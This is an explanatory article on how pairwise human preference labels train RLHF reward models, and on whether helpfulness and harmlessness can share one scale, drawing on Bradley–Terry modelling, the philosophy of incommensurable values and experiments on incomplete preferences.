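# Human preference comparisons between outcomes of different kinds, and the reward models trained on them

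## How a comparison between two answers becomes a reward

A reward model gives a numerical score to any answer from a chatbot. Developers train it on preference labels, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. They then use the scores to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot produces answers, receives a score for each, and learns to produce answers that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it played a large part in turning language models into products such as ChatGPT.

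A chatbot starts as a language model that can only continue a text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (latest version November 2026). Given the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006, the raw model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with an internet gambling law and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, called post-training, answered in two sentences. RLHF is the part of post-training that teaches a model which of two passable answers people would prefer, because nobody can write a rule for that.

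Often one answer is more helpful and the other is less harmful. Helpfulness and harmlessness are attributes, which are qualities people use to judge answers. Two options are outcomes of different kinds when each is better on a different attribute. A reward model still has to score both on a single scale.

### One pair, from question to label

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Answer A gives the daily limit, the amount at which the drug begins to damage the liver, and the time before symptoms appear. A parent whose child has got into the medicine cabinet could act on it at once, and so could a person planning an overdose. Answer B gives no figures and tells the reader to keep to the leaflet and to ring a pharmacist or a poison line. A is more helpful but B is more harmless, because B offers little to a person who means harm and less than A to everybody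 else.

An annotator, usually a paid contractor, reads the two answers side by side under written instructions. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, included pages of guidance on ranking answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook. The rating scale varies. On a five-point scale, the middle point means a tie. The eight-point scale used in 2022 by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has no middle point, so the annotator must favor one answer.

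Suppose the annotator thinks of the rare reader in despair and marks B as slightly better. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces graded choices to a winner and a loser before training, which discards the "slightly". The training example then contains only the prompt, the chosen answer (B) and the rejected answer (A). It doesn't record the annotator's reason or that A was the more useful reply.

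### The formula that turns labels into scores

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with one change. In place of a prediction of the next word, a small added layer puts out a single number for the prompt and answer together. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers. Training needs a rule that connects these scores to people's choices, and the standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of a preference a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

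P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives B a 50% chance of being chosen. If B scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, so about 73 annotators in 100 should choose B. If B scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%.

Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means that they adjust it until the labels they collected become as probable as possible. In practice they minimise a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

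loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

| Score gap in favour of B | Predicted share choosing B | Loss if the label says B | Loss if the label says A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The loss is large when a label contradicts a confident prediction and almost zero when it confirms one. The gradient is also larger when the prediction is further from the label. After a "B" label, training raises B's score relative to A's, and the size of the gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the predicted share for B. That is 0.5 when the scores are level and 0.12 when B already leads by 2.

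Suppose 100 annotators judge the medicine pair and 90 choose B. Widening the gap lowers the loss on those 90 labels and raises it on the other 10. The two effects balance when the predicted share choosing B is exactly 90%, which puts the gap at ln(90/10) = ln 9, or about 2.2. If the pair has only a single label, for B, widening the gap always lowers the loss on that label a little further. The gap is then limited by the many other labels the same network must fit, and by stopping training early. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train for a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

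The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so the labels don't set a zero point or indicate whether both answers are good or both are bad. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the labels also don't directly determine how an answer about painkillers should score relative to an answer about tax.

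The size of the gap also depends on assumptions about human error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however clear the choice. Under that assumption, 10 of the 100 annotators answer at random, 5 for each answer. The same 90/10 split then implies odds of 85 to 5, or 17 to 1, among the attentive annotators, and the gap grows from 2.2 to 2.8. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation, not a law of nature. Stanford's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of an online textbook on learning from preferences, warns that the logistic form builds in assumptions about human cognition that may not hold.

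### From the score to the chatbot

Once the reward model is trained, it replaces the annotators. The chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and the learning algorithm makes the words of high-scoring answers more probable. The medicine pair can also affect the scores of answers about other drugs. If the reward model now scores cautious replies about painkillers higher, it may do the same for cautious replies about sleeping pills, which no annotator compared.

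Left to chase the score alone, the chatbot would drift into whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

average score − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving.

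The exact best solution to this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and B's score is 2.2 higher. With β at 1, the trained model gives B nine times as often as A, which matches the split among the annotators. With β at 0.5 the ratio is 81 to 1, and with β at 0.1 it is about 3.5 billion to 1. Real training stops well short of this solution, but the example shows why the size of a score gap matters as well as its sign, and how a minority view among annotators can almost disappear from the chatbot's behaviour.

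### What a label can and cannot carry

The label on the medicine pair is *ordinal* information: it ranks B above A. *Cardinal* information would also include how much better B is. The reward model's scores look cardinal, since a gap of 2.2 is more than twice a gap of 1, but the gaps reflect how often people agree, and nearly everyone can agree about a trivial difference. For Llama 2, Meta tried to include some information about strength of preference by adding a margin to the loss, which required a wider gap where annotators had expressed a stronger preference. Lambert recounts that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

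*Commensurable* is easily confused with *comparable*. Values are commensurable if one common scale can measure them. Helpfulness and harmlessness would be commensurable if, on that scale, the good of helping some number of parents in an emergency equalled the harm of making one overdose easier. Options are comparable if someone can rank them in some stated respect, with or without such a scale. A pharmacist might be quite sure that B is the better reply to a stranger whose purpose is unknown, even with no number in mind for how many parents helped would offset one overdose.

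Another annotator might be unable to rank the pair. If they neither prefer one answer nor find the two equally good, their preferences are *incomplete*. This differs from a tie because a slight improvement to either answer would break a tie, but might still leave this annotator without a preference. Most labelling screens have no option for recording the difference.

"Coarse" means different things for judgements and labels. A judgement is coarse if it stays the same when one option becomes slightly better or worse. For example, adding the poison line's telephone number to answer A would not change a coarse judgement of the pair. A label is coarse if it omits the size of the difference between the options. An annotator who found B slightly better and a colleague who found A appalling would both record only that B is better.

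*Risk-insensitive* can likewise describe a judgement or a label, and means that it changes too little as a danger changes in probability or severity. For example, one asker in a million may intend an overdose, or one in a hundred, and the drug may cause a night of nausea or death. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of annotators choose B when one asker in a million intends an overdose and 62% when one in a hundred does. The judgements are then insensitive to probability, and the fitted gap rises only from 0.41 to 0.49 while the risk grows ten-thousandfold. A label can also be insensitive when the judgement behind it is not. An annotator who prefers B slightly in the nausea case and strongly in the fatal one will enter "B" both times.

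### How pairwise labels came into use

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers assess legal work, credits the psychologist L. L. Thurstone with observing in 1927 that raters tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they assign an absolute value to one. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula in 1952. It is closely related to the Elo rating in chess, in which the difference between two players' points predicts the chance that one beats the other.

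Christiano and colleagues applied the method to modern neural networks in 2017. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and said which clip showed the better behaviour. An average answer took three to five seconds. Most of the tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. Even at this early stage, contractors could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the data, so the reward model was never trained on those answers.

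Most of those tasks also had a true score, which the researchers hid from the learner and later used to check the result. Although a question about painkillers has no such score, researchers applied the method to language models within a few years. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), the first such work, in 2019, had people pick the best of four texts, and work on summaries from 2020 onwards used pairs. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on comparisons for some 33,000 prompts, and it said that it had trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

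### What human labels still do

In 2022 people were almost the only source of such judgements. By 2026 developers have three substitutes, and each handles the medicine pair differently.

The cheapest source of comparisons is AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human annotator. In the best-known version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a model picks the answer that better fits a principle from the list. Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, whereas AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. An AI judge must still rank A against B, so how it resolves conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on the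 principles and on what it learned in its own training.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* replaces judgement with automatic checks, giving a reward when a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. Lambert describes it, together with training models to reason, as the main area of innovation in post-training. A program could check the dose figures in answer A, but not whether the chatbot ought to state them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even where answers can be checked, someone still has to decide what else to reward, such as style or brevity, and by how much.

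Rubrics extend this kind of training to open-ended questions. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights. A language model scores each answer against the criteria and combines the scores into one number. For the medicine question, a rubric might give 5 points for stating the daily limit and 3 for naming a poison line, and subtract 4 for details useful only to someone planning an overdose. Whoever writes the rubric must still trade attributes against each other, but does so in advance, through weights that anyone can read.

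Companies publish so little that it is hard to tell how far these methods have displaced human labels. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most model providers still depend heavily on RLHF with pairwise comparisons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents AI feedback as the answer to the difficulty of collecting human labels at scale. Lambert's textbook, which gives the fullest account, says that academic experiments find AI-made preference data performs comparably, but that leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage and the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown. It advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human labels as a project grows. No open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it,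 so outsiders have to work from partial releases such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

Companies also use human comparisons to test finished models. Lambert reports that Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers, reached annual revenue of roughly $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to companies.

There is some evidence that people judge quality more accurately with quick overall comparisons than with rubrics. Yang and colleagues had a language model write legal documents for 30 realistic tasks at three levels of quality, and asked practising lawyers to judge them both by rubric and in pairs. The ranking from the pairs matched the intended order closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is perfect. The correlation for the rubric scores was 0.150, and scoring by rubric took more than twice as long. The gap looked smaller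 for single judgements, with 67% of the pairwise choices favouring the document meant to be better, against 54% for the rubrics. These results strongly favour comparison, but the documents were designed to differ in overall quality. The lawyers did not have to choose between a bold draft that exposed the client to risk and a safe one that won the client less, which would be the legal counterpart of the medicine pair. The study also cites other work in which training on rubrics beat training on preference labels at following instructions.

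### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about two things in such comparisons. One is whether different values share a single scale. A reward model scores answers as if they do. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that one number has to represent, and Lambert and colleagues identify the belief that all preferences can be quantified as an assumption the field inherited. If a common scale exists, better data would measure the gap between A and B more exactly. Otherwise the gap is an artifact of the reward model, however many labels it was trained on. Lambert leans towards the sceptical view in *The Nature of Preferences*, arguing that such modelling at best compresses many dimensions into one.

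The other dispute is over whether annotators should give each pair a single overall label or a separate label for each attribute. For the medicine pair, separate labels would record that A was more helpful and B less harmful. An annotator who gives a single label weighs the attributes in a few seconds and leaves no record of how. With separate labels, the developer has to do the weighing and state how much a win on each attribute counts.

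## Whether different kinds of value share one scale

Most theories of choice assume, as reward models do, that a person can value any two options on one scale, however different the options are. Nineteenth-century economists such as Francis Edgeworth took that scale to be pleasure. Later economists doubted that anyone could measure pleasure, so they kept a numerical scale but stopped treating it as a measure of pleasure. Modern economists infer this number, called *utility*, from people's choices, and assume only that people choose as if they were maximising it. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, find the assumption of a single scale in psychology and neuroscience too, and argue that it is wrong.

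### Trade-offs and utility functions

The plainest evidence for a common scale is that people choose between unlike things every day. They rent a smaller flat to live nearer work, or take a job that pays less but leaves their evenings free. The psychologist Jonathan Baron gives the example of a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise her chance of a miscarriage by one in 100,000. Baron argues that she would accept the treatment without hesitating, so she must be able to weigh her own health against the pregnancy. If the added risk were one in three, she might hesitate for a long time, which we would also expect of someone weighing two quantities.

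Economists also have a mathematical argument. In 1954 Gérard Debreu proved that any preferences that meet three conditions have a utility function, which gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers and equally good options get the same number. Preferences are *complete* if, for every two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are *transitive* if someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. They are *continuous* if someone who prefers B to A still prefers B after any small enough change to either option.

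Continuity is the least obvious of these. An annotator might always choose the less harmful answer and consider helpfulness only when two answers are exactly equally harmless. Given two equally harmless answers, this annotator would prefer one that was far more helpful, but would switch to the other if it became even slightly safer. If harmlessness varies along a continuum, no utility function fits these preferences. Each level of harmlessness would need its own interval on the number line to hold the answers that share that level but differ in helpfulness. These intervals cannot overlap, and each contains at least one fraction. But a continuum has more points than there are fractions, so there cannot be a separate interval for every level. The philosopher James Griffin calls this relation between values trumping, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007)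 includes it among the ways two values can lack a common measure.

This difficulty does not arise for chatbot answers. They are finite strings of characters, so they can in principle all be listed, and for options that can be listed, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function. One such function gives the first answer on the list a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, and scores each answer by the total weight of all the answers the person likes less. If the person prefers X to Y, they also prefer X to everything they like less than Y, so X's score includes all the weight in Y's score plus the weight of Y itself. Any order of the list works, but each order produces different gaps between the scores. A utility function of this kind is therefore purely ordinal, meaning that it ranks the answers but the sizes of its gaps mean nothing.

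### Noise as a measuring rod

The gaps acquire a meaning if people's choices are noisy. Suppose one person judges the same pair of answers 100 times, with long enough intervals to forget the earlier verdicts, and chooses B 73 times. The usual way to interpret such a record in machine learning, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is the Boltzmann model, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to

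exp(k × U)

where U is the option's expected utility and k measures how reliably the person acts on it. With k at zero the choices are random, and as k grows the person picks the better option almost every time. For two options this is the Bradley–Terry model, with k × U as the score. Choices reveal only the product of k and U, so the unit of the scale is the person's own noise: a gap of 1 is the gap at which that person picks the better option 73% of the time.

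Scores on a single scale cannot fit every pattern of choices. If someone picks B over A 73% of the time, and C over B 73% of the time, each pair has a score gap of 1. The gap between A and C must then be 2, which means the person must pick C over A about 88% of the time. In terms of odds, multiplying about 2.7 to 1 by itself gives about 7.4 to 1. If the person picked C over A only 60% of the time, no three scores would fit. So when choice frequencies across different kinds of options are consistent in this way, they are evidence that one quantity underlies the choices.

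Neuroscientists have looked for that quantity in the brain. Walasek and Brown summarise many studies in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, both at the front of the brain, and in the striatum, deeper inside, follows the value that people place on money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. In a 2010 experiment by David Smith and colleagues, the rewards were money and pictures of attractive faces, and activity in one part of the prefrontal region tracked the rate at which people would exchange one for the other. This is roughly what one would expect if the brain converted both rewards into a common currency.

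### Two candidates for one post

The psychologists Walasek and Brown base their argument on the idea of a *covering value*. The philosopher Ruth Chang used the term in her introduction to a 1997 collection of essays for the respect in which a comparison holds. One thing is better than another only in some respect. For example, cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming present, and oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy.

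Suppose a research university has two candidates for one post. One has an h-index of 62, meaning 62 papers with at least 62 citations each, and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The university's guidance is to consider both research and teaching. Walasek and Brown deny that there is any further value, such as "academic quality", by which the first candidate's 22-point lead in h-index could either outweigh or fail to outweigh the 3-point deficit in teaching.

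They accept that people make trade-offs. Two attributes can offset each other when both serve the same covering value. If one standard deviation of extraversion improves teaching by 0.7 of a standard deviation, and one of conscientiousness improves it by 0.4, then a candidate who is one standard deviation less extraverted can make up for it by being 1.75 standard deviations more conscientious. The weights would be different for research. Similarly, an annotator could trade off information about a painkiller's daily limit against information about how long symptoms take to appear, since both make an answer more helpful. The annotator could still have no rate at which either offsets the harm of assisting an overdose.

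Walasek and Brown concede that nobody can prove a common scale does not exist, but they argue that several puzzling findings would make sense without one. The amount people will pay to relieve pain depends heavily on how much money they have available. When people set punitive damages in money, their judgements are erratic unless somebody supplies a scale. People also cannot match the loudness of a sound to the brightness of a light in a way that holds up when the context changes. If people had a common scale, all of these conversions ought to be simple.

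The finding about pain is weaker evidence against a common scale than it looks, because a richer person can sensibly pay more for the same relief. It counts only where the difference in money is too small to change what money is worth to the person. The mismatch between loudness and brightness concerns the strength of sensations, and Walasek and Brown accept that values could share a scale even if sensations did not. People who judge chatbot answers are given written instructions, and their task is narrower than that of any of these participants.

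### The small-improvement argument

Even without a common scale, people may be able to rank two options. A separate argument, which dates back at least to 1958, concerns the ranking itself. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a philosopher:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 of salary is better than the legal career without it.
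3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. If the two original careers had been equally good, then anything better than one of them would also have been better than the other. So they were not equally good.

The conclusion is that neither career is better and that the two are not equal. The same argument can be used to test whether preferences are incomplete. An annotator might be unable to choose between answer A, which gives the figures for the painkiller, and the cautious answer B. When the poison line's telephone number is added to A, the annotator agrees that this improves A, but still can't choose between the improved A and B. No scores fit these judgements, because if A and B have the same score and the improved A scores higher than A, it must also score higher than B.

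A believer in one scale can reply that perhaps one career is better and the chooser doesn't know which. The philosopher Donald Regan takes this view, holding that of any two things described fully enough, one is better or they are exactly equal. Chang answers with an example in which you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. The question is only how the drinks taste to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes the same point about a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. An exact forecast of how much he would contribute and how much she would suffer would not have made the choice easy.

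These replies work best when no relevant fact is missing, but the medicine pair lacks some. The annotator doesn't know how many of the people who ask about a dangerous dose intend to take one, or whether the figures would change what they do. An annotator who can't decide between A and B may therefore have a common scale but not know where the answers fall on it.

### Vague, unranked or on a par

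The philosopher John Broome thinks that vagueness explains any such cases that ignorance does not. It can be neither true nor false that the legal career is better, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Broome's argument depends on the principle that if it is false that the philosophical career is better, and not false that the legal one is, then the legal one is better, because even the slightest asymmetry is enough to make it so. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, replies that this principle is plausible only for things that already have a cardinal measure, as weights do.

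Chang's own view is that such options are *on a par*. Philosophers usually assume that if two things are comparable, the first is better than, worse than or equal to the second, and she argues that parity is a fourth possibility. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose that neither was more creative, and that the small-improvement argument shows they were not equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, since he is far more creative. Chang argues that one small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. So Mozart must also be comparable with the sculptor one step up from Talentlessi, and with the next, all the way back to Michelangelo.

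Chang's argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) argues that this resemblance defeats the argument and that the argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable with". Chang limits the argument to cases where an advantage in one respect can offset a disadvantage in another. Suppose instead that each outcome is a pair of numbers giving two people's well-being, and that one outcome is better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Then (10, 9) and (9, 10) are unranked, but raising the 9 in the second pair to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so one small change creates a ranking where there was none.

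That condition separates her from Walasek and Brown, although they took covering values from her work. Chang allows a covering value to be just a list of everything that matters, such as "goodness as a career", and thinks that people can balance the items on it, if only roughly. In the 1997 *Introduction*, she wrote that in her view no two options are incomparable. Walasek and Brown deny that anyone can balance research against teaching at all. Both positions are a problem for a single score. If options can be on a par, that is a fourth way for two answers to be related, and a score can only be larger than, smaller than or equal to another. If covering values have no common measure, a single score doesn't measure anything.

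### Ranks, votes and a cycle

Walasek and Brown argue that someone who must choose without a common scale has only two basic strategies: to go by one covering value alone, or to count how many covering values favour each option. Both strategies need only ranks. Suppose one car is three units better than another on economy and six units worse on performance. If economy and performance have no exchange rate, it helps to know which car is better on each, but not by how much.

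Counting the covering values on each side is a kind of election in which the attributes are the voters, so it is subject to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Arrow showed that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining voters' rankings into one complete and transitive ranking can meet all four of the following requirements. The rule must work whatever the voters' rankings are. If every voter ranks X above Y, the combined ranking must too. The order of X and Y in the combined ranking must depend only on how the voters rank those two. And no single voter may settle every comparison regardless of the others.

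Three answers to the same prompt are enough to show the problem. Suppose that an annotator judges them on three attributes, where 3 is the best mark:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An annotator comparing answers X, Y and Z might prefer whichever wins on more attributes. If X beats Y on helpfulness and clarity, Y beats Z on helpfulness and harmlessness, and Z beats X on harmlessness and clarity, the annotator prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No three scores can reproduce those preferences, because X's score would have to be higher than itself. An annotator with a common scale would avoid the cycle. For example, if the best answer on each attribute got 3 points, the second 2 and the worst 1, and the weights were 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for harmlessness and 0.2 for clarity, X would total 2.2, Y 2.1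 and Z 1.7. Other weights might change the order but could not produce a cycle.

Ranks can also make a preference depend on what else is available. Walasek and Brown describe three apartments ranked on seven attributes. The first comes top on three attributes and the other two come top on two each, so the first looks like the best choice. It also has the best average rank, 1.86 against 2.00 and 2.14. But if somebody else takes the second apartment, the third beats the first on four of the seven attributes, even though neither has changed.

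Walasek and Brown overstate the case when they call such inconsistency an inevitable consequence of having no common scale. An annotator who always went by harmlessness would rank the three answers Y, Z, X and never contradict themselves. That strategy violates only Arrow's requirement that no single voter decide everything, and an individual doesn't have to take every attribute into account. Counting wins also cannot produce a cycle if the answers run in a line from the most forthcoming to the most guarded and the marks on each attribute fall steadily on either side of a single best point. In the table, helpfulness and harmlessness fit that pattern, but clarity does not, because Y, the middle answer, is the least clear. The theorem does support the prediction that people who use only ranks and let several attributes count will contradict themselves on some sets of options.

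### What each side can answer

People who believe in a common scale have a simple explanation for why someone declines to rank two options. The person may be indifferent, or so close to indifferent that they don't notice a small improvement in one option. Ordinary choice records can't distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the options, because people pick something in either case. Some experimenters have tried to separate the two by letting participants answer that they cannot compare the options.

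Another answer is that utility was never meant to describe thought. A utility function that fits someone's choices can be useful even if the person chose by rule of thumb. The developer of a reward model can make the same defence, because they want the scores to predict labels and may not care how annotators arrived at them. Walasek and Brown accept this use of utility within its limits. It works only to the extent that people's choices are consistent, and it could not represent someone who steadily preferred answer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

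Some philosophers add that a person with unranked pairs is open to exploitation. Someone who has the improved answer A, and has no preference between it and B, may agree to swap it for B. If they also have no preference between B and the original A, they may then swap B for the original A and end up with something plainly worse than what they started with. This argument has some force as a claim about how people ought to choose, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records several replies, for instance that anyone who keeps switching careers has missed what makes a career worth having. The argument is poor evidence about how people do choose. Walasek and Brown report little sign that incoherent choices leave people poorer, less healthy or less happy.

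Walasek and Brown answer the argument from everyday choice by pointing out that people can choose quickly and predictably without weighing anything. Baron's patient might follow a rule such as "deal with the danger to life first". They argue that most daily choices are easy because only one covering value matters at the time. A thirsty person takes the sorbet and a hungry one takes the fries, without working out how much thirst equals how much hunger. So the fact that people choose does not prove that they weigh. But this account explains less well why Baron's choice should become harder as the added risk grows, since a fixed rule would give the same easy answer at any risk. A rule with a threshold would explain the change, but something would have to set the threshold.

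The dispute over the brain studies is also unresolved. The neuroscientists Steven Piantadosi and Benjamin Hayden showed in 2015 that a simple heuristic, choosing only by the attribute on which the options vary most, can mimic the predictions of many utility models. A correlation between brain activity and value could therefore appear in people who never compute a utility. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa objected that the heuristic needs options that share their attributes, so it fails when the goods are of different kinds, as they constantly are in real life. Walasek and Brown suggest that the activity may reflect how well an option meets whichever covering value applies to the choice. That fits the responses to smells and faces taken one at a time, but it fits less easily with a signal that tracked the exchange rate between faces and money. However, an exchange rate that holds in one task may not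 hold in the next.

Completeness is the weakest point in the case from utility theory, because economists usually assume it and collect data in ways that tend to hide any failure. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of preference labels, calling the procedure "flawed from the start" because annotators must generally pick an answer and cannot respond "these cannot be compared". A fully rational annotator who does not rank some pairs of answers will then seem to make mistakes, because forced choices between them look just like noise. The criticism does not apply to every dataset, since the contractors in the 2017 robot and Atari experiments could decline to compare two clips.

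Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They describe a person making a decision in three stages: evaluating the options on each value separately, *commensurating*, which means working out an exchange rate between the values for that occasion, and then deciding. The second stage may succeed in one context and fail in another. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship may find no rate at all. On this account, a utility function is at best an approximation, and learning a reward from people's choices is suitable for narrow tasks in which they are willing to trade off their values. The philosopher Henry Richardson calls part of this idea *weak commensurability*, meaning that some value ranks the options in each conflict, but it need not be the same value every time. Using one reward model to score answers to every kind of prompt requires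 the stronger assumption that the exchange rate carries over from one prompt to another or varies in a way that the model can learn.

### Where the predictions part

Small improvements offer the clearest test of whether two outcomes share one scale. In an invented example, an annotator who judges the medicine pair many times picks A over B half the time, and picks A with the telephone number over plain A 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A and B have equal scores and the improved A scores ln(95/5), or about 2.9, above both, so the annotator should also pick the improved A over B 95% of the time. If A and B are instead on a par or unranked, the annotator should still pick the improved A over B only about half the time.

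A share of 55% would be strong evidence against the Bradley–Terry model but only weak evidence against a common scale. Two answers that differ in only one line are easy to tell apart, so an annotator may judge them with much less noise than two quite different answers. A model with one scale and unequal noise could therefore fit all three shares. To distinguish this model from parity, an experimenter would have to improve A in several steps. The share choosing A over B should rise a little at every step if there is a common scale, whereas under parity it should stay flat over a range of improvements and then begin to climb.

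Cycles are a second test, but only if they consistently run in the same direction, because noise also produces cycles. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the three pairs among X, Y and Z would produce a cycle one time in four, equally often in either direction. Someone who counts winning attributes should produce the same cycle every time, from X to Y to Z and back to X. The judgements also have to come from one person. If the columns of the table are three annotators instead of three attributes, their majority verdicts still form the cycle, even though each annotator has a consistent ranking.

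The two sides also make different predictions about annotators who are instructed to judge two attributes together. Walasek and Brown imagine a shopper comparing two smartphones after hearing that battery life matters most. They expect the familiar effects of context, in which adding a third phone changes the choice between the other two, to disappear. Likewise, an annotator whose instructions name only harmlessness should become consistent, and should reverse some verdicts when the instructions name helpfulness instead. A common scale is compatible with that reversal, because the question has changed. But when the instructions ask for both attributes, the verdict on Walasek and Brown's account will depend on which one is foremost in the annotator's mind, perhaps because the previous prompt was about self-harm or about a spreadsheet. An annotator with a stable common scale would trade helpfulness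 for harmlessness at the same rate after either prompt.

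## Experiments on people who cannot rank two options

A forced choice looks the same on record whether the person prefers the option they pick, finds the two equally good or cannot rank them. Repeating the question doesn't show which is true, because a person's answer may change if they are indifferent, have no ranking, or have a weak preference and make mistakes.

An "I don't know" button helps identify people who cannot rank two options, but economists are wary of answers that have no consequences for the participant, since a bored participant could press the button to finish sooner. If the experimenter instead picks at random for everyone who presses it, people who like leaving a choice to chance will press it too. Several experimenters have therefore designed payments meant to make it worthwhile to admit having no ranking, but only when that is true.

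### Gambles for money

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) recruited more than 1,300 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise, and another paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

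The researchers told participants that an algorithm would learn their preferences from these rankings, then give them the gamble it predicted they would prefer from a pair they had never seen. The algorithm ignored every pair marked "I don't know", but a guess could lead it to infer a preference the participant did not have. Participants received $5, and one in ten also received a bonus averaging $12.10.

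In the main sample of 639 people, 39% left at least one pair unranked, and they did so for an average of 3.3 pairs out of 50. Across the whole sample, participants left only about 3% of comparisons unranked.

Participants seem to have understood the difference between "the same" and "I don't know". When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. When the researchers hid some of the payoffs or wrote them as complicated sums for another 200 people, 76% left at least one pair unranked. Telling people the exact probabilities made almost no difference, with 37% still leaving a pair unranked. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mostly unsure how much risk they wanted to take, and less often unsure about the odds.

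The same participants also judged the same pairs with only two answers available, some before the four-answer version and some after. In 14% of the cases where they stated a clear preference with four answers available, they picked the other gamble with only two. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that participants were unable to rank these pairs but didn't know it, which would raise the share of participants with incomplete preferences to 98%. But ordinary mistakes would produce much the same figure, because someone who errs on 14% of pairs, independently each time, has about one chance in a thousand of judging 45 pairs without a reversal.

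More tellingly, the pairs with the most reversals were also the ones that other participants most often left unranked, with a correlation of about 0.8. Participants also tended to leave a pair unranked when the payoffs were far apart, and to call the gambles equal when the payoffs were close. This is what one would expect if people find it hard to weigh a large gain in one respect against a large loss in another, but also if they have a single scale and make larger errors when they compare unlike options.

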